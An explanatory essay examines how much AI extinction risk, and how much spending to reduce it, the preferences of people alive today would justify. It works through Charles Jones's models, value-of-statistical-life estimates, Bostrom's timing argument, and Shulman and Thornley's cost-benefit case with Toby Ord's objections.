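# How much AI risk would the preferences of people alive today justify?

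## What it means to count only people alive today

If advanced artificial intelligence killed everyone, the people alive at the time would lose the rest of their lives, and no later generations would exist. Many well-known arguments for caution about AI rely on the second loss, because an enormous number of people might live in the future. Some economists and philosophers instead ask what AI policy would follow if only the preferences of people alive today counted.

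Two papers by the Stanford economist Charles Jones reach conclusions that seem hard to reconcile. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) values each American life at $10 million and gives future generations no value. He concludes that a population facing a 1% risk that AI kills everyone should spend 15.8% of GDP a year for a decade to reduce that risk. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) uses the same $10 million figure to ask how high a risk of extinction would be worth accepting for AI's benefits. If AI speeds up economic growth and doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, his answer is 29% or 26.5%, depending on how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

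So people who value their lives at the same rate should apparently give up nearly a sixth of their income to shrink a 1% risk, and also accept a risk more than 25 times as large. Jones sees no contradiction, and calls the later question "complementary" to the earlier one. He also warned, in the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research article *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), that his results on accepting risk are neither predictions nor prescriptions. Understanding each number still requires working out where the values in the model come from, whose values they are, and which decision they are supposed to guide.

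### Where the values come from

Calibrating a model means choosing numbers for its parameters. A model of AI risk needs numbers for how much people value staying alive, how much they gain from being richer, and how much less they care about later benefits. The calibration base is the group of people whose preferences set those numbers.

There are two ways to get these numbers. Descriptive calibration takes them from what people choose, for example the extra pay they require to do a dangerous job. Prescriptive calibration takes them from an ethical argument about what a decision-maker ought to care about.

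Economists argued over this difference in the climate change debate. In his 2006 review for the British government, Nicholas Stern set pure time preference (caring less about a benefit only because it comes later) at 0.1% a year. He argued that a person's date of birth is no reason to give their welfare less weight, and used a rate above zero only to allow for the chance that humanity might not survive. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, objected that such a low rate did not fit how people save and invest. He used 1.5% and tuned his model to match actual market returns. Stern called for deep cuts in emissions at once, while Nordhaus favored a gradual start, mostly because they discounted the future differently.

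The $10 million figure in Jones's papers is descriptive, at least in spirit. American government agencies use figures of about that size to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, and those figures are based on the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of death. There is no such rate for the welfare of future generations. Jones says that adding a term for them to his model is mathematically easy, but that choosing a number for it raises hard philosophical issues. He also makes a prescriptive judgement in the 2023 paper, where he prefers some values for the curvature over consumption (how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer) partly because he finds the implications of the others unappealing. That is a judgement about what society ought to accept, in a model that otherwise takes its values from behaviour.

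A writer's method affects what could prove them wrong. Evidence about citizens' choices can refute the claim that they already value their lives enough to justify a policy, but answering a claim about what they ought to value requires a moral argument.

Neither method can establish how dangerous AI is or whether it could lengthen anybody's life, because those facts don't depend on the calibration base. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk, which includes both extinction and catastrophes that permanently destroy humanity's prospects, was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. For one illustration in the 2023 paper, he assumes an annual risk of 1% or 2% and says both values are "completely made up". Two people with identical preferences could disagree completely about AI policy if one thinks the danger is 1% and the other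 thinks it is 50%.

### Three things "the living" can mean

The phrase "only people alive today count" can refer to the self-interest of the living, to all their preferences, or to a moral view on which only certain people matter. Writers easily shift between these meanings, which can lead to different policies.

On the narrowest reading, each person cares only about their own survival and consumption. Jones assumes this in the spending paper's baseline, which he calls "selfish" and in which the term for future generations is zero. This assumption makes the case for spending on safety stronger, because if purely selfish people would pay for it, people who also love their children presumably would too.

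The second reading counts everything living people want, including what they want for others, such as their children. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of an old person with a beloved grandchild. Out of self-interest alone, the old person should want superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) soon, since they may not live to benefit from it otherwise. The grandchild has decades to wait for a safer version, so a grandparent who cares about the grandchild as well as themselves may prefer some delay. Bostrom points out that young people also care about their parents and grandparents, who have less time left. He guesses that the effects of concern for kin might roughly cancel out.

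Perhaps it does for the timing of AI, but it is much less clear that other unselfish preferences cancel. In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic objected that a count of life-years leaves out some of ordinary people's values, such as wanting the world not to end and, for some, wanting to live in a world they can understand. Jones mentions a similar gap in his own model. A selfish person should be indifferent between a certainty that a tenth of the population will die and a 10% chance that everyone will, since their own chance of dying is 10% either way. Many people feel that the chance of everyone dying is worse. That feeling is a preference of the living, so it counts under the second reading but not the first.

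Counting only people alive today still includes their concern for people not yet born. Longtermism is the moral view that effects on the far future, including on people not yet born, should weigh heavily in decisions now, whether or not living people care about them. But some living people do care, and what they would pay for the sake of the far future is part of their altruistic willingness to pay, meaning what they would give up for others, the unborn included. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley distinguish this willingness to pay from longtermism as a moral view. Their main argument "assumes only that the present generation matters". They then allow that governments should also fund "pure longtermist goods", such as refuges to help civilization recover from a catastrophe, as far as present people are willing to pay for them. A government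 could build such a refuge on that basis without taking any view on the moral importance of the unborn.

The third reading is a person-affecting ethic, on which an outcome matters only through its effects on people who exist, or will exist whatever we choose. Bostrom adopts a version that focuses on the interests of existing people, and contrasts it with an impersonal perspective that includes every possible future generation. The person-affecting view is a claim about what makes an outcome good, so asking people what they want couldn't establish it. On this view, the grandparent's life and the grandchild's life each count once, directly, so there is no need to ask what the grandparent wants. Adding up everyone's preferences would instead count the grandchild's survival twice, because both the grandchild and the grandparent want it.

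Willingness to pay rises with income, so adding it up gives more weight to the preferences of the rich. A person-affecting ethic can weigh everyone equally, or give extra weight to people who are badly off, as Bostrom does in one part of his analysis. It is also possible to explore the person-affecting view without holding it. In the LessWrong discussion, someone defending the paper declined to call the view correct, and offered it as one possible component of a more plausible view.

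Jones's two papers do not, strictly, use the same one of these bases. In the spending paper a single representative person decides. In the paper on accepting risk, the decision-maker is a utilitarian planner who adds up the welfare of everyone alive at each date, including people born along the way. Total welfare is

U = ∫ e^(−ρt) · N(t) · u(c(t)) dt, with N(t) = N₀ · e^((b − m)t),

where ρ is the rate of pure time preference, N(t) is the population at time t, u(c) is the welfare a person gets from consumption c, b is the birth rate and m is the mortality hazard, the probability per year of dying from ordinary causes. Newborns therefore enter the sum. *A.I. Dilemma* readers have taken this at face value: *Modifying Jones' AI Dilemma Model*, an online essay that extends the model, takes the standpoint of a "total utilitarian social planner".

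The cut-offs of 29% and 26.5% can still be treated as the answer a selfish living population would give, provided its members discount their own future at 1% a year. Multiplying the two exponentials gives welfare at time t the weight e^(−(ρ − b + m)t). The time preference and the birth rate appear only as the difference ρ − b, which Jones sets at 1%. That difference fits a planner with 2% time preference in a world with a 1% birth rate, but it also fits a population with 1% time preference and no births. In the second case, the sum includes only the people alive at the start, each weighted by their chance of still being alive. The 1% discount rate is an assumption about these people that Jones did not derive from evidence about them.

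### Three decisions that the values might guide

Even with the base settled, "how much AI risk is justified?" could be a question about spending, about going ahead, or about timing.

In the spending paper, Jones assumes that somebody will develop AI. He varies mitigation spending, the money spent to lower extinction risk while development continues. People give up consumption for a better chance of survival. They can't stop AI development in this model, and the benefits of AI barely matter to the calculation, except that a better future makes survival worth more.

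By contrast, the richer model in *The A.I. Dilemma* treats the risk as a one-time gamble that money cannot improve, and society chooses only whether to take it. The model gives a cut-off, which is the highest extinction risk at which going ahead with AI is still better, by the model's measure, than never doing so. The cut-off is a maximum, and reducing a risk that falls below it can still be worth a lot. A patient who would accept a 25% chance of dying in an operation, because the disease is worse, would still pay a great deal for a surgeon who could lower the chance to 5%.

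Bostrom mainly asks how long to wait before launching AI. He lets the risk fall over time as safety research progresses, and weighs that reduction against the deaths from ordinary causes in the meantime. Neither of Jones's set-ups includes the option of launching later. Jones acknowledges this, writing that it may be best to delay AI until the risk can be lowered, and that calculations like his apply once it can't be lowered any further.

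### Who is in the base, and when

Once waiting is an option, "people alive today" becomes ambiguous, because the group of people alive changes over time. An early draft of Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* shows how quickly, using an imaginary country with a million births a year and a constant mortality rate of 1%, which keeps its population at 100 million. The table tracks the people who were alive at the start.

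| Years from the start | Original members still alive (millions) | People born since and still alive (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 10 | 90.5 | 9.5 |
| 25 | 77.9 | 22.1 |
| 50 | 60.7 | 39.3 |

The invented country's population never changes, but after 50 years about two in five of its people were not part of the original base. Real populations differ somewhat because old people die at higher rates than young people. Shulman and Thornley compare the number of Americans in 2025 with the projected number aged ten or over in 2035 and find a fall of 6.45%, slightly less than in the invented country. Bostrom puts worldwide deaths at 170,000 a day, which is about 62 million a year, or about 620 million over ten years if the rate held.

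An estimate may also count only the people of one country. Jones's $10 million is an American figure, and he applies it to the average American, although extinction would kill everyone. A participant in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* noted that governments usually give little weight to people not yet conceived, and relatively little to living people in other countries. The people who build AI may not share the preferences of their fellow citizens or of people worldwide. In the SIEPR article, Jones worries that AI entrepreneurs may tolerate more risk than the average person.

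An analyst can fix the list of people who count at the start or update it to include whoever is alive at each date. With a fixed list, a child born in 2030 counts for nothing in a decision about launching AI in 2036. This seems odd, since the child will be alive then and have as much to lose as anyone. A person-affecting moralist deciding in 2036 would certainly include that child. The people on a fixed list also get older every year. Jones in effect uses a fixed list in the spending paper. His representative American is 40 and has 40 years left, worth $10 million. The danger comes ten years later, when that person has only 30 years left, so Jones lowers the value to $7.5 million. If the list were updated and the mix of ages stayed the same, the typical person on it would still be 40 at that date, and there would be no reason to lower the value.

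## The value of a statistical life and its use for extinction

Economists call the $10 million that Jones assigns to the representative American a value of a statistical life (VSL), because it scales up what people pay for small changes in risk to one whole expected death. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), in *Mortality Risk Valuation*, explains the scaling with an imaginary survey. Suppose that each of 100,000 people would pay $100, on average, to lower their own risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die:

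VSL = willingness to pay ÷ reduction in risk = $100 ÷ 0.00001 = $10 million.

The $10 million is the total that a large group would pay for each member to be a little safer. Nobody in this survey put a price on their own certain death, or on anybody else's.

Most estimates come from wages. Economists compare workers with similar skills whose jobs have different death rates, and measure the extra pay for the extra danger. If a job adds 1 in 10,000 to a worker's annual risk of death and pays $1,000 a year more than a similar safe job, the VSL is again $10 million. This method requires that workers know how dangerous their jobs are and that economists can separate the danger from everything else that affects pay. Workers who choose dangerous jobs may also mind danger less than other people do. Spending on smoke detectors or car safety features gives similar evidence. Researchers also use surveys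 to ask people directly what they would pay. Surveys can cover risks that no job carries, but respondents don't actually have to pay. EPA's standard figure draws on 26 studies, 21 about wages and five based on surveys.

### What American agencies use now

EPA's standard figure is $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which its analysts adjust to the year they are studying. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in an update effective March 2026, gives $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The Department of Health and Human Services' *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley 2026) gives a central value of $14.1 million for 2026 and a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million. Jones's $10 million is about 30% below both central figures but well inside the HHS range.

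While those two departments were raising their numbers, EPA stopped using a VSL for some of its most important rules. In a January 2026 rule on emissions from gas turbines, it said it would no longer put a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. The Regulatory Review's *Valuing the Benefits of Reducing Fine Particles* (2026) quotes a passage saying that the agency's past practice had given the public a "false sense of precision". Arnold & Porter's *Cost Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026) notes that EPA will still quantify emissions reductions, and ABC News (2026) reported that its administrator told critics it would still consider lives saved when setting limits. Kip Viscusi, a Vanderbilt professor who helped develop the government's system for pricing health risks, told Carrier Management (2026) that a value of zero for expected lives saved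 was "unprecedented".

The omission can reverse the conclusion of a cost-benefit analysis. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimates that the health benefits lost through EPA's repeal of greenhouse gas standards for power plants are worth more than twice the cost savings the agency estimated.

EPA's stated reason was low confidence in its modelling of the health effects, rather than a new view of how people trade money for safety. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, reply that uncertainty is a reason to publish a range of estimates, as EPA had done for decades, and that the agency kept publishing uncertain cost estimates. The same disagreement could arise over AI and be sharper, because scientists know far more about how soot affects lungs than anyone knows about the probability that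 AI kills everyone. Hubbell and Krupnick's answer seems right for AI too, since an analyst can run the calculation for a range of risks.

### From a small risk to extinction

Jones applies the VSL to AI by multiplying it by the risk of death. Someone with a VSL of $10 million would pay 1% of that, or $100,000, to remove a 1% risk of death. This is more than American annual GDP per person, which is about $85,000. With the newer official VSL figures, the payment would be about $141,000.

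The sum is large relative to annual income, but the VSL covers all the years a person has left, perhaps 40 of them. Spread over 20 years, $100,000 is $5,000 a year, or about 6% of GDP per person. Spread over ten years, it is about 12%. These amounts are the most that people would pay to remove the whole risk. How much a society should spend also depends on how far the money would lower the risk, which Jones adds separately in his spending model.

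The idea is older than the current debate about AI. Jones credits the American judge Richard Posner (2004) and Jason Matheny (2007) with using the value of life to argue that people should be willing to pay a lot to avoid various existential risks.

Jones's models need the VSL as a ratio rather than in dollars, and his two papers use different ratios. In the spending paper he divides $10 million by annual American consumption of $56,000 per person, and gets about 180. The remaining life of a 40-year-old is worth around 180 years of consumption. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones first divides $10 million by the 40 years that person has left, which gives $250,000 for a year of life, and then by consumption of about $40,000. A year of life is worth about six years of consumption. In the notation of his model, this second ratio is

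v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) · c),

where u(c) is again welfare at consumption c, and u′(c) is the extra welfare from one more dollar. Dividing by u′(c) turns welfare into dollars, and dividing by c turns dollars into years of consumption.

The two ratios are not quite consistent, since 40 years worth six years of consumption each would make a remaining life worth 240 years of consumption, not 180. Most of the gap comes from using different consumption figures, $40,000 and $56,000. Discounting also matters, because Jones divides the value of a life equally across all 40 years, whereas HHS gives later years less weight. At a 3% discount rate, Kearsley counts the 40.7 years an average 40-year-old has left as 23.1 discounted years, which makes each year worth more. The table applies both methods to Jones's $10 million.

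| Years of life in the divisor | Ratio with consumption of $40,000 | Ratio with consumption of $56,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 (no discounting) | 6.3 | 4.5 |
| 23.1 (3% discounting) | 10.8 | 7.7 |

This choice can change the conclusion even when the value of a statistical life stays at $10 million. In Jones's simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and, in one illustration, carries an annual extinction risk of 2%. Society should then use AI only while a year of life is worth less than 10 ÷ 2 = 5 years of consumption. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, society should never use AI. If it is worth 4.5, and curvature over consumption is the lowest that Jones considers, society should use AI for five years and accept a total extinction risk of about 9.5%.

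### Does the rate hold at 1%, 10% or 30%?

EPA's rules typically lower people's risk of death by no more than 1 in 1,000 a year, and the agency says its values apply to changes of about that size. A 1% risk is ten times larger than the top of that range, and a 30% risk is 300 times larger. Somewhere in between, multiplying the risk by a fixed value per life must stop giving realistic answers. At $10 million a life, a person would pay $3 million to remove a 30% risk, which is almost all that someone earning $85,000 a year would make in 40 years. The same calculation has that person paying $10 million to avoid certain death, about three times those earnings.

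Jones's own welfare function allows a check on where the breakdown comes. It has the form

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1,

where γ is the curvature over consumption, death counts as zero, and Jones picks the constant ū so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption. Set a person's present consumption at 1, and suppose they face one immediate risk of death, p. The largest share of consumption, s, that they would give up for the rest of their life to remove the risk solves u(1 − s) = (1 − p) · u(1). When γ is 2, the answer is s = 6p / (1 + 6p). A similar equation gives the permanent rise in consumption that would persuade them to accept the risk.

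| Risk of death | Simple multiplication | Most they would give up, γ = 1 | Most they would give up, γ = 2 | Rise needed to accept it, γ = 1 | Rise needed to accept it, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 5.8% | 5.7% | 6.2% | 6.5% |
| 10% | 60% | 45% | 37.5% | 95% | 200% |
| 30% | 180% | 83% | 64% | about 1,200% | no rise is enough |

Multiplying the value of a statistical life by the risk gives nearly the right estimate of what people would pay to avoid a 1% risk, the level Jones uses for his $100,000 example. At 10%, it overstates what they would pay by a third or more, and at 30%, the estimate is more than they have. They would still pay a lot, giving up 64% of their income for life.

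For small risks, the amount a person would pay to remove a danger is almost the same as the compensation they would need to accept it, so a single VSL can represent both. At a 10% risk, the two amounts differ greatly. With γ at 2, a person would give up 37.5% of their consumption to remove the risk, but would accept it only if their consumption tripled. Above a risk of 1 in 7, no increase in consumption would be enough. A single VSL therefore cannot determine both how much to spend to reduce a large AI risk and how large a risk to accept in return for higher consumption. Both depend on γ, and studies of small risks provide little evidence about its value.

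All of this assumes that people's preferences follow Jones's curve. Wage studies can't confirm it, because ordinary jobs don't carry a 10% annual risk of death.

### Young and old, rich and poor

Extinction would kill people of every age, so a single VSL has to represent all of them. EPA uses one value regardless of age or income, but politics and limited evidence are a large part of the reason, so this doesn't necessarily mean that people of different ages make the same trade between money and safety. When EPA applied a "senior discount" to people over 65 in a 2003 analysis, there was a public outcry, and agencies have avoided lower values for older people since.

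The Consumer Product Safety Commission tried the opposite adjustment in its 2024 guidance, which valued people under 18 at twice the adult figure, or about $26 million. The commission withdrew the guidance in February 2026, saying in the Federal Register (2026) that the evidence came from only four surveys, of groups such as parents in Milan and in Orlando, Florida. It also objected that a person's value would halve on their 18th birthday. The commission showed that nobody has good measurements of the difference between adults and children, but it did not show that there is no difference.

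Another method values each year of life equally. At Jones's $250,000 a year, a 20-year-old with 60 years left would have a VSL of $15 million, and a 75-year-old with 12 years left one of $3 million. The choice of method makes little difference to the American total for extinction, because the typical American is close to 40. But it greatly affects who would want to pay, and the value of reducing any danger that mostly threatens one age group.

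Differences in income are harder to handle. HHS assumes that the VSL rises in proportion to income. If the same rule holds across countries, people in a country with a tenth of American income have a VSL of $1 million and would pay $10,000 to remove a 1% risk. That is still more than a year of their income, so Jones's conclusion would still hold as a share of GDP, although the dollar amount would be far smaller.

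But Jones's welfare function does not follow that rule, because it makes the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, rise as people get richer. With γ at 2, somebody who consumes half as much as the average American has a VSL of about $2.1 million, rather than the $5 million the rule would give. At a seventh of American consumption, or about $5,700 a year, the value of life falls to zero, and below that the function implies that people would be better off dead. Billions of people live on less than that, and they clearly don't think they would be better off dead. With γ at 1 the problem mostly goes away, since somebody at a tenth of American consumption still values a year of life at 3.7 years of consumption.

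Jones draws the milder conclusion from the same pattern that people in the poorest countries would be more willing to gamble with their lives for much higher living standards. That may be true, since extra consumption matters more to people who have little of it. But Jones's function is fitted to the average American, so it is poor evidence of how much more risk people in the poorest countries would take. An estimate for everyone alive today would need VSLs from many more countries.

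### Is a 10% chance that everyone dies like the death of one in ten?

A VSL describes a danger that kills a few people in a large population, whereas extinction is a single event that kills everyone or no one. Jones's models treat a 10% chance of extinction like the certain death of a random tenth of the population, though he concedes that many people would not. A summary of his 2023 lecture in Princeton's Markus' Academy series connects this equal treatment to the utilitarian planner in *The A.I. Dilemma*, who gives the two kinds of death the same weight.

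Even someone who cares only about their own family has reason to consider extinction worse than their own death. A worker in a dangerous job can expect their family to outlive them and inherit their savings and any life insurance, whereas extinction would leave no heirs. Someone who takes comfort in what they will leave behind should therefore pay more to avoid a risk of extinction than to avoid an equal risk of dying while their family survives. Studies of wages measure only what people would pay to avoid the second kind of risk.

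Grief, however, is a reason to prefer the risk of extinction. If one person in ten dies at random, someone with ten close friends and relatives has about a 65% chance of losing at least one. If there is instead a 10% chance that everyone dies, they have a 90% chance of losing nobody, and otherwise they die too and don't grieve. A person who cared about their family but not about humanity as a whole could reasonably prefer the risk of extinction.

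For most people, concern for everyone else probably outweighs this, and survey evidence suggests that many see extinction as worse than the deaths alone. EPA also reports that many studies find people willing to pay more for a risk reduction that also covers others. If so, because Jones treats the two cases alike, his spending paper recommends too little spending and *The A.I. Dilemma* gives cut-off risks that are too high.

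### Covid-19 as a test

Jones opens the spending paper with Covid-19, a danger to a whole society. The pandemic killed 1.3 million Americans, a mortality rate he puts at around 0.3%, and the country lost nearly 4% of GDP as people and businesses cut back their activity. He suggests that if Americans "spent" 4% of GDP on a risk of 0.3%, a similar effort against an AI risk at least that large could be worthwhile.

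At $10 million a life, removing a 0.3% risk would be worth $30,000 a person, or about 35% of a year's GDP. The 4% that the country lost is about $3,400 a person at today's GDP. Dividing $3,400 by 0.3% gives a VSL of $1.1 million, about a ninth of Jones's figure, which might suggest that Americans in a real emergency valued their lives at much less than agencies assume.

That would be a mistake, because the 0.3% is the share of people who died despite the precautions. The 4% should be weighed against the deaths the precautions prevented, and that number is uncertain. At $10 million a life, a loss of $3,400 a person is worth bearing if it saves one person in about 2,900, which is roughly a ninth of the actual death toll. Americans may have done too little if the precautions saved many more people than that, and they overpaid if the precautions saved fewer.

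No one chose the 4% either. It came from people staying at home, government orders, illness and falling demand abroad, and many of those who lost work were young people at low risk from the disease. Jones himself says there is little sense that the amount was optimal, and that the comparison is also weaker because the pandemic was fairly short.

In a 2020 paper, Jones and the economists Robert Hall and Peter Klenow used an early estimate that Covid-19 would kill 0.44% of people to calculate that Americans should have been willing to give up as much as 28% of GDP to avoid all the deaths. This is seven times the 4% they actually lost, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because many of the deaths happened despite that loss.

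The 28% is also lower than simple multiplication would suggest. It equals about 64 years of income for each death avoided, while $10 million is about 118 years of income at $85,000 a year. Age probably explains much of the difference, since Covid-19 mostly killed older people, who had fewer years to lose. Extinction would also kill the young, so avoiding each 1% of extinction risk should be worth more than avoiding a 1% death rate from Covid-19.

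Covid-19 showed that a rich country will accept losing several percent of its income when it faces an obvious danger of well under 1%. Most of that loss came after people had started dying, whereas spending to prevent extinction would have to come before anyone had died of it, based on a probability that experts dispute.

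## The argument that governments need no concern for the far future to act

Shulman and Thornley argue that the American government should use the value of a statistical life (VSL) to decide how much to spend on preventing disasters that could kill most of humanity, as it already does for road safety. They think this would lead it to spend far more than it does now.

When Shulman and Thornley released the argument as a working paper in 2024, Carl Shulman was an adviser to the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and Elliott Thornley worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) included the final version in *Essays on Longtermism*, an Oxford University Press collection with chapters by supporters and critics of longtermism. The argument has four premises:

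1. Democratic governments should fund a measure when standard cost-benefit analysis shows that it is worth more to their citizens than it costs.
2. People now alive face a substantial risk of dying in a global catastrophe, meaning an event that kills at least 5 billion people.
3. Governments could buy measures that lower this risk for less than the reduction is worth.
4. Governments spend far less than those measures would cost.

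It follows that governments should spend far more than they do, even if future generations don't matter at all.

One reason to rely on cost-benefit analysis is that the American government already does. Executive orders since the Reagan administration have required agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations, and courts have struck down rules when agencies gave the results too little attention. The EPA's retreat from valuing some health benefits makes this practice look less settled than when Shulman and Thornley wrote, but it doesn't affect their reasoning about what governments ought to do.

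### The risk, the measures and their price

Most of the risk estimates come from Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher whose book *The Precipice* (2020) estimates the chance of various existential catastrophes over the next 100 years. An existential catastrophe has to do permanent damage, so a nuclear war that killed billions would not count if the survivors eventually recovered. Shulman and Thornley therefore use Ord's 5% estimate for a full-scale nuclear war instead of his 0.1% estimate for an existential catastrophe caused by nuclear war.

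| Danger | Risk over 100 years | Cost of the proposed measures over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | up to $10 billion |
| Engineered pandemics | 3% | about $300 billion |
| Nuclear war | 5% | up to $10 billion |

If the dangers are independent, the chance that at least one happens over the century is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17%. Spread evenly, that is 1.85% per decade. The world will probably have fewer than 9 billion people until 2035, so an event that kills 5 billion would kill at least five people in nine. This gives an average American about a 1% chance of dying in a global catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times their chance of dying in a car accident.

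The AI estimate is the most speculative of these, as Shulman and Thornley acknowledge. Ord got his 10% by multiplying a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 by a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if it arrives. Some of those catastrophes might leave people permanently powerless without killing 5 billion of them, so on this count 10% is too high for a calculation about deaths. But Shulman and Thornley expect human-level AI sooner than Ord did, which would move more of the century's risk into the next few decades. They also mention that the most dangerous period for AI might be more than ten years away. There is no particular reason to think these errors cancel out.

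Although AI accounts for more than half of the estimated risk, pandemic measures would receive about 94% of the money. The largest item is the biodefense spending in President Biden's 2023 budget request, $88.2 billion over five years, which Shulman and Thornley extend to ten years. It would pay for better protective equipment and for prototype vaccines against the virus families most likely to cause pandemics, among other things. The next largest is a Nucleic Acid Observatory, a network that would check rivers and wastewater for unusual changes in the biological agents they contain. It would cost $18.4 billion to set up and $10.4 billion a year to run. The nuclear measures include taking American missiles off hair-trigger alert. The AI money would go to research on making powerful systems do what people intend, on how those systems work internally, and on governance.

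These items add up to $319.6 billion, which Shulman and Thornley round up to $400 billion. That is $40 billion a year, or about 0.14% of American GDP.

They assume that the package would lower the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000. To support this, they ask the reader to imagine an enormous number of possible worlds, all consistent with what we know about our own, and to consider whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. They call this a low bar. The package would have to remove about a twentieth of the 1.85% risk, which does seem modest for a program of this size. But the assumption is a judgement, and the whole calculation depends on it.

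### Redoing the calculation

The benefit to Americans is

benefit = cut in risk × share who would die × population × VSL ÷ (1 + discount rate)^years.

With cautious assumptions, this gives

0.001 × 5/9 × 330 million × $7 million ÷ 1.07^10 ≈ $650 billion,

which Shulman and Thornley round down to $646 billion. The $7 million is the bottom of the range that the Department of Transportation used for 2021, which ran up to $16.5 million with a main value of $11.8 million. The 7% is the higher of the two discount rates that the White House's regulatory office told agencies to use. They also suppose that the government pays the full cost at the start and gets the benefit only at the end of the ten years. Even so, the package is worth 1.6 times its cost.

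If a catastrophe were prevented in 2035, about 20% of the American life-years saved would belong to people who were not alive in 2025. Excluding those life-years reduces the benefit to $517 billion, which is still enough for the package to pass a cost-benefit test.

They think a cut of 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate than 0.1. With that cut, the department's main VSL and a discount rate of 3%, the benefit rises to about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost. The table repeats both versions with a cut in risk one-tenth the size.

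| Assumptions | Benefit | Benefit ÷ cost | Benefit if the cut is ten times smaller | Benefit ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | $646 billion | 1.6 | $65 billion | 0.16 |
| Cautious, only Americans alive in 2025 | $517 billion | 1.3 | $52 billion | 0.13 |
| Less cautious | $8.05 trillion | 20 | $805 billion | 2.0 |
| Less cautious, only Americans alive in 2025 | $6.44 trillion | 16 | $644 billion | 1.6 |

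So the package would still be worth its cost after a tenfold error under their less cautious assumptions, but would fall far short under the cautious ones. After two tenfold errors, it would not be worth its cost under either set. The less cautious benefit is about twelve times the cautious one. A factor of five in that difference comes from assuming a larger cut in risk, for which they offer no separate evidence.

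The benefit depends on the 1.85% risk, even though that figure never appears in the formula. If the true risk were ten times smaller, at 0.185%, a cut of 0.1 percentage points would remove more than half of it. It is more reasonable to assume that the measures would still remove about a twentieth of the risk, which would make the benefit ten times smaller too. Overestimating the risk by a factor of ten therefore inflates the estimated benefit as much as overestimating the measures' effectiveness by a factor of ten.

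The cautious result also depends on how an analyst values life. At $100,000 for each year of healthy life, Shulman and Thornley get $412 billion, just above the $400 billion cost. Counting only people already alive would reduce this to about $330 billion, below that cost but slightly above the itemized $319.6 billion. At $50,000 a year, an older threshold that American researchers still cite, the package as a whole fails on the cautious assumptions. Shulman and Thornley argue that this threshold never had much justification and is out of date.

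### What is left if the estimates are ten times too high

The package is a bundle of very different measures, so parts of it can be worth buying even if the whole is not.

The pandemic measures also have a justification that doesn't depend on preventing global catastrophes. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated that Covid-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion. At that cost, cutting the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, and the measures cost about $30 billion a year. Pandemics this bad have happened about once a century, so the annual chance is around 1% and the measures would need to remove a fifth of it. Shulman and Thornley think this is easily achievable. If they are right, even someone who thinks an engineered virus is extremely unlikely to cause extinction should support the spending. But if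 the measures removed only a fiftieth of the risk, this justification would fail too.

The AI measures cost so little that they need to achieve much less to be worth funding. On the cautious assumptions, and counting only Americans alive in 2025, $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by about 0.002 percentage points, or 1 in 50,000. Ord's figure for AI implies a risk of about 1% per decade. The money would have to remove only 0.2% of that risk, or 2% if the risk is ten times smaller than Ord thinks. It is hard to be confident that AI safety research would do less than this, unless one thinks it doesn't work at all or makes AI more dangerous by helping companies build more powerful systems.

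This makes the argument for some AI safety spending much stronger than the argument for the full package. But $10 billion over a decade is tiny compared with the 1% of GDP a year or more that Jones finds justified in most of the cases he models. Shulman and Thornley's method tests whether a particular package is worth its price, but a government can't use it to work out when further spending would no longer be worthwhile.

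### Ord's objections to the numbers

Shulman and Thornley posted an earlier version on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Ord replied at length. He was sympathetic to the idea that concern for the living is enough to justify substantial spending, but did not think they had quite shown it.

One of Ord's objections was that a government should judge each part of a package separately. If the benefits are only 1.6 times the cost on average, some measures probably cost more than they are worth, and the government should drop them. Thornley agreed that measures should be judged separately, but replied that the assumptions were very conservative and that each measure would plausibly pass by itself under more reasonable ones. He then added the paragraph with the higher ratios, which is also in the published chapter. This answers Ord only as far as readers trust the higher estimates, since Shulman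 and Thornley never say how much of the reduction in risk comes from each measure.

Ord also noted that the case is much weaker outside the United States. Britain has a fifth as many people, and he thought its government valued a life at about a fifth as much, so the benefits to Britain would be roughly 25 times smaller. Even the $8 trillion figure would shrink to about $320 billion, less than the cost of the package, although some measures would cost Britain less because an observatory for a smaller country needs fewer sites. Thornley answered that countries could share the cost. When everyone in the world is counted, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves at least 5 million lives on average, at about $80,000 each, far less per life than any single country would pay alone.

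But Ord noted that such agreements are hard to reach even when every country would gain. Thornley's example of success was the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Cost-benefit analysis had suggested that the United States would gain from acting alone, and would gain more if others joined. The AI measures may be similar, because one large country could afford them alone.

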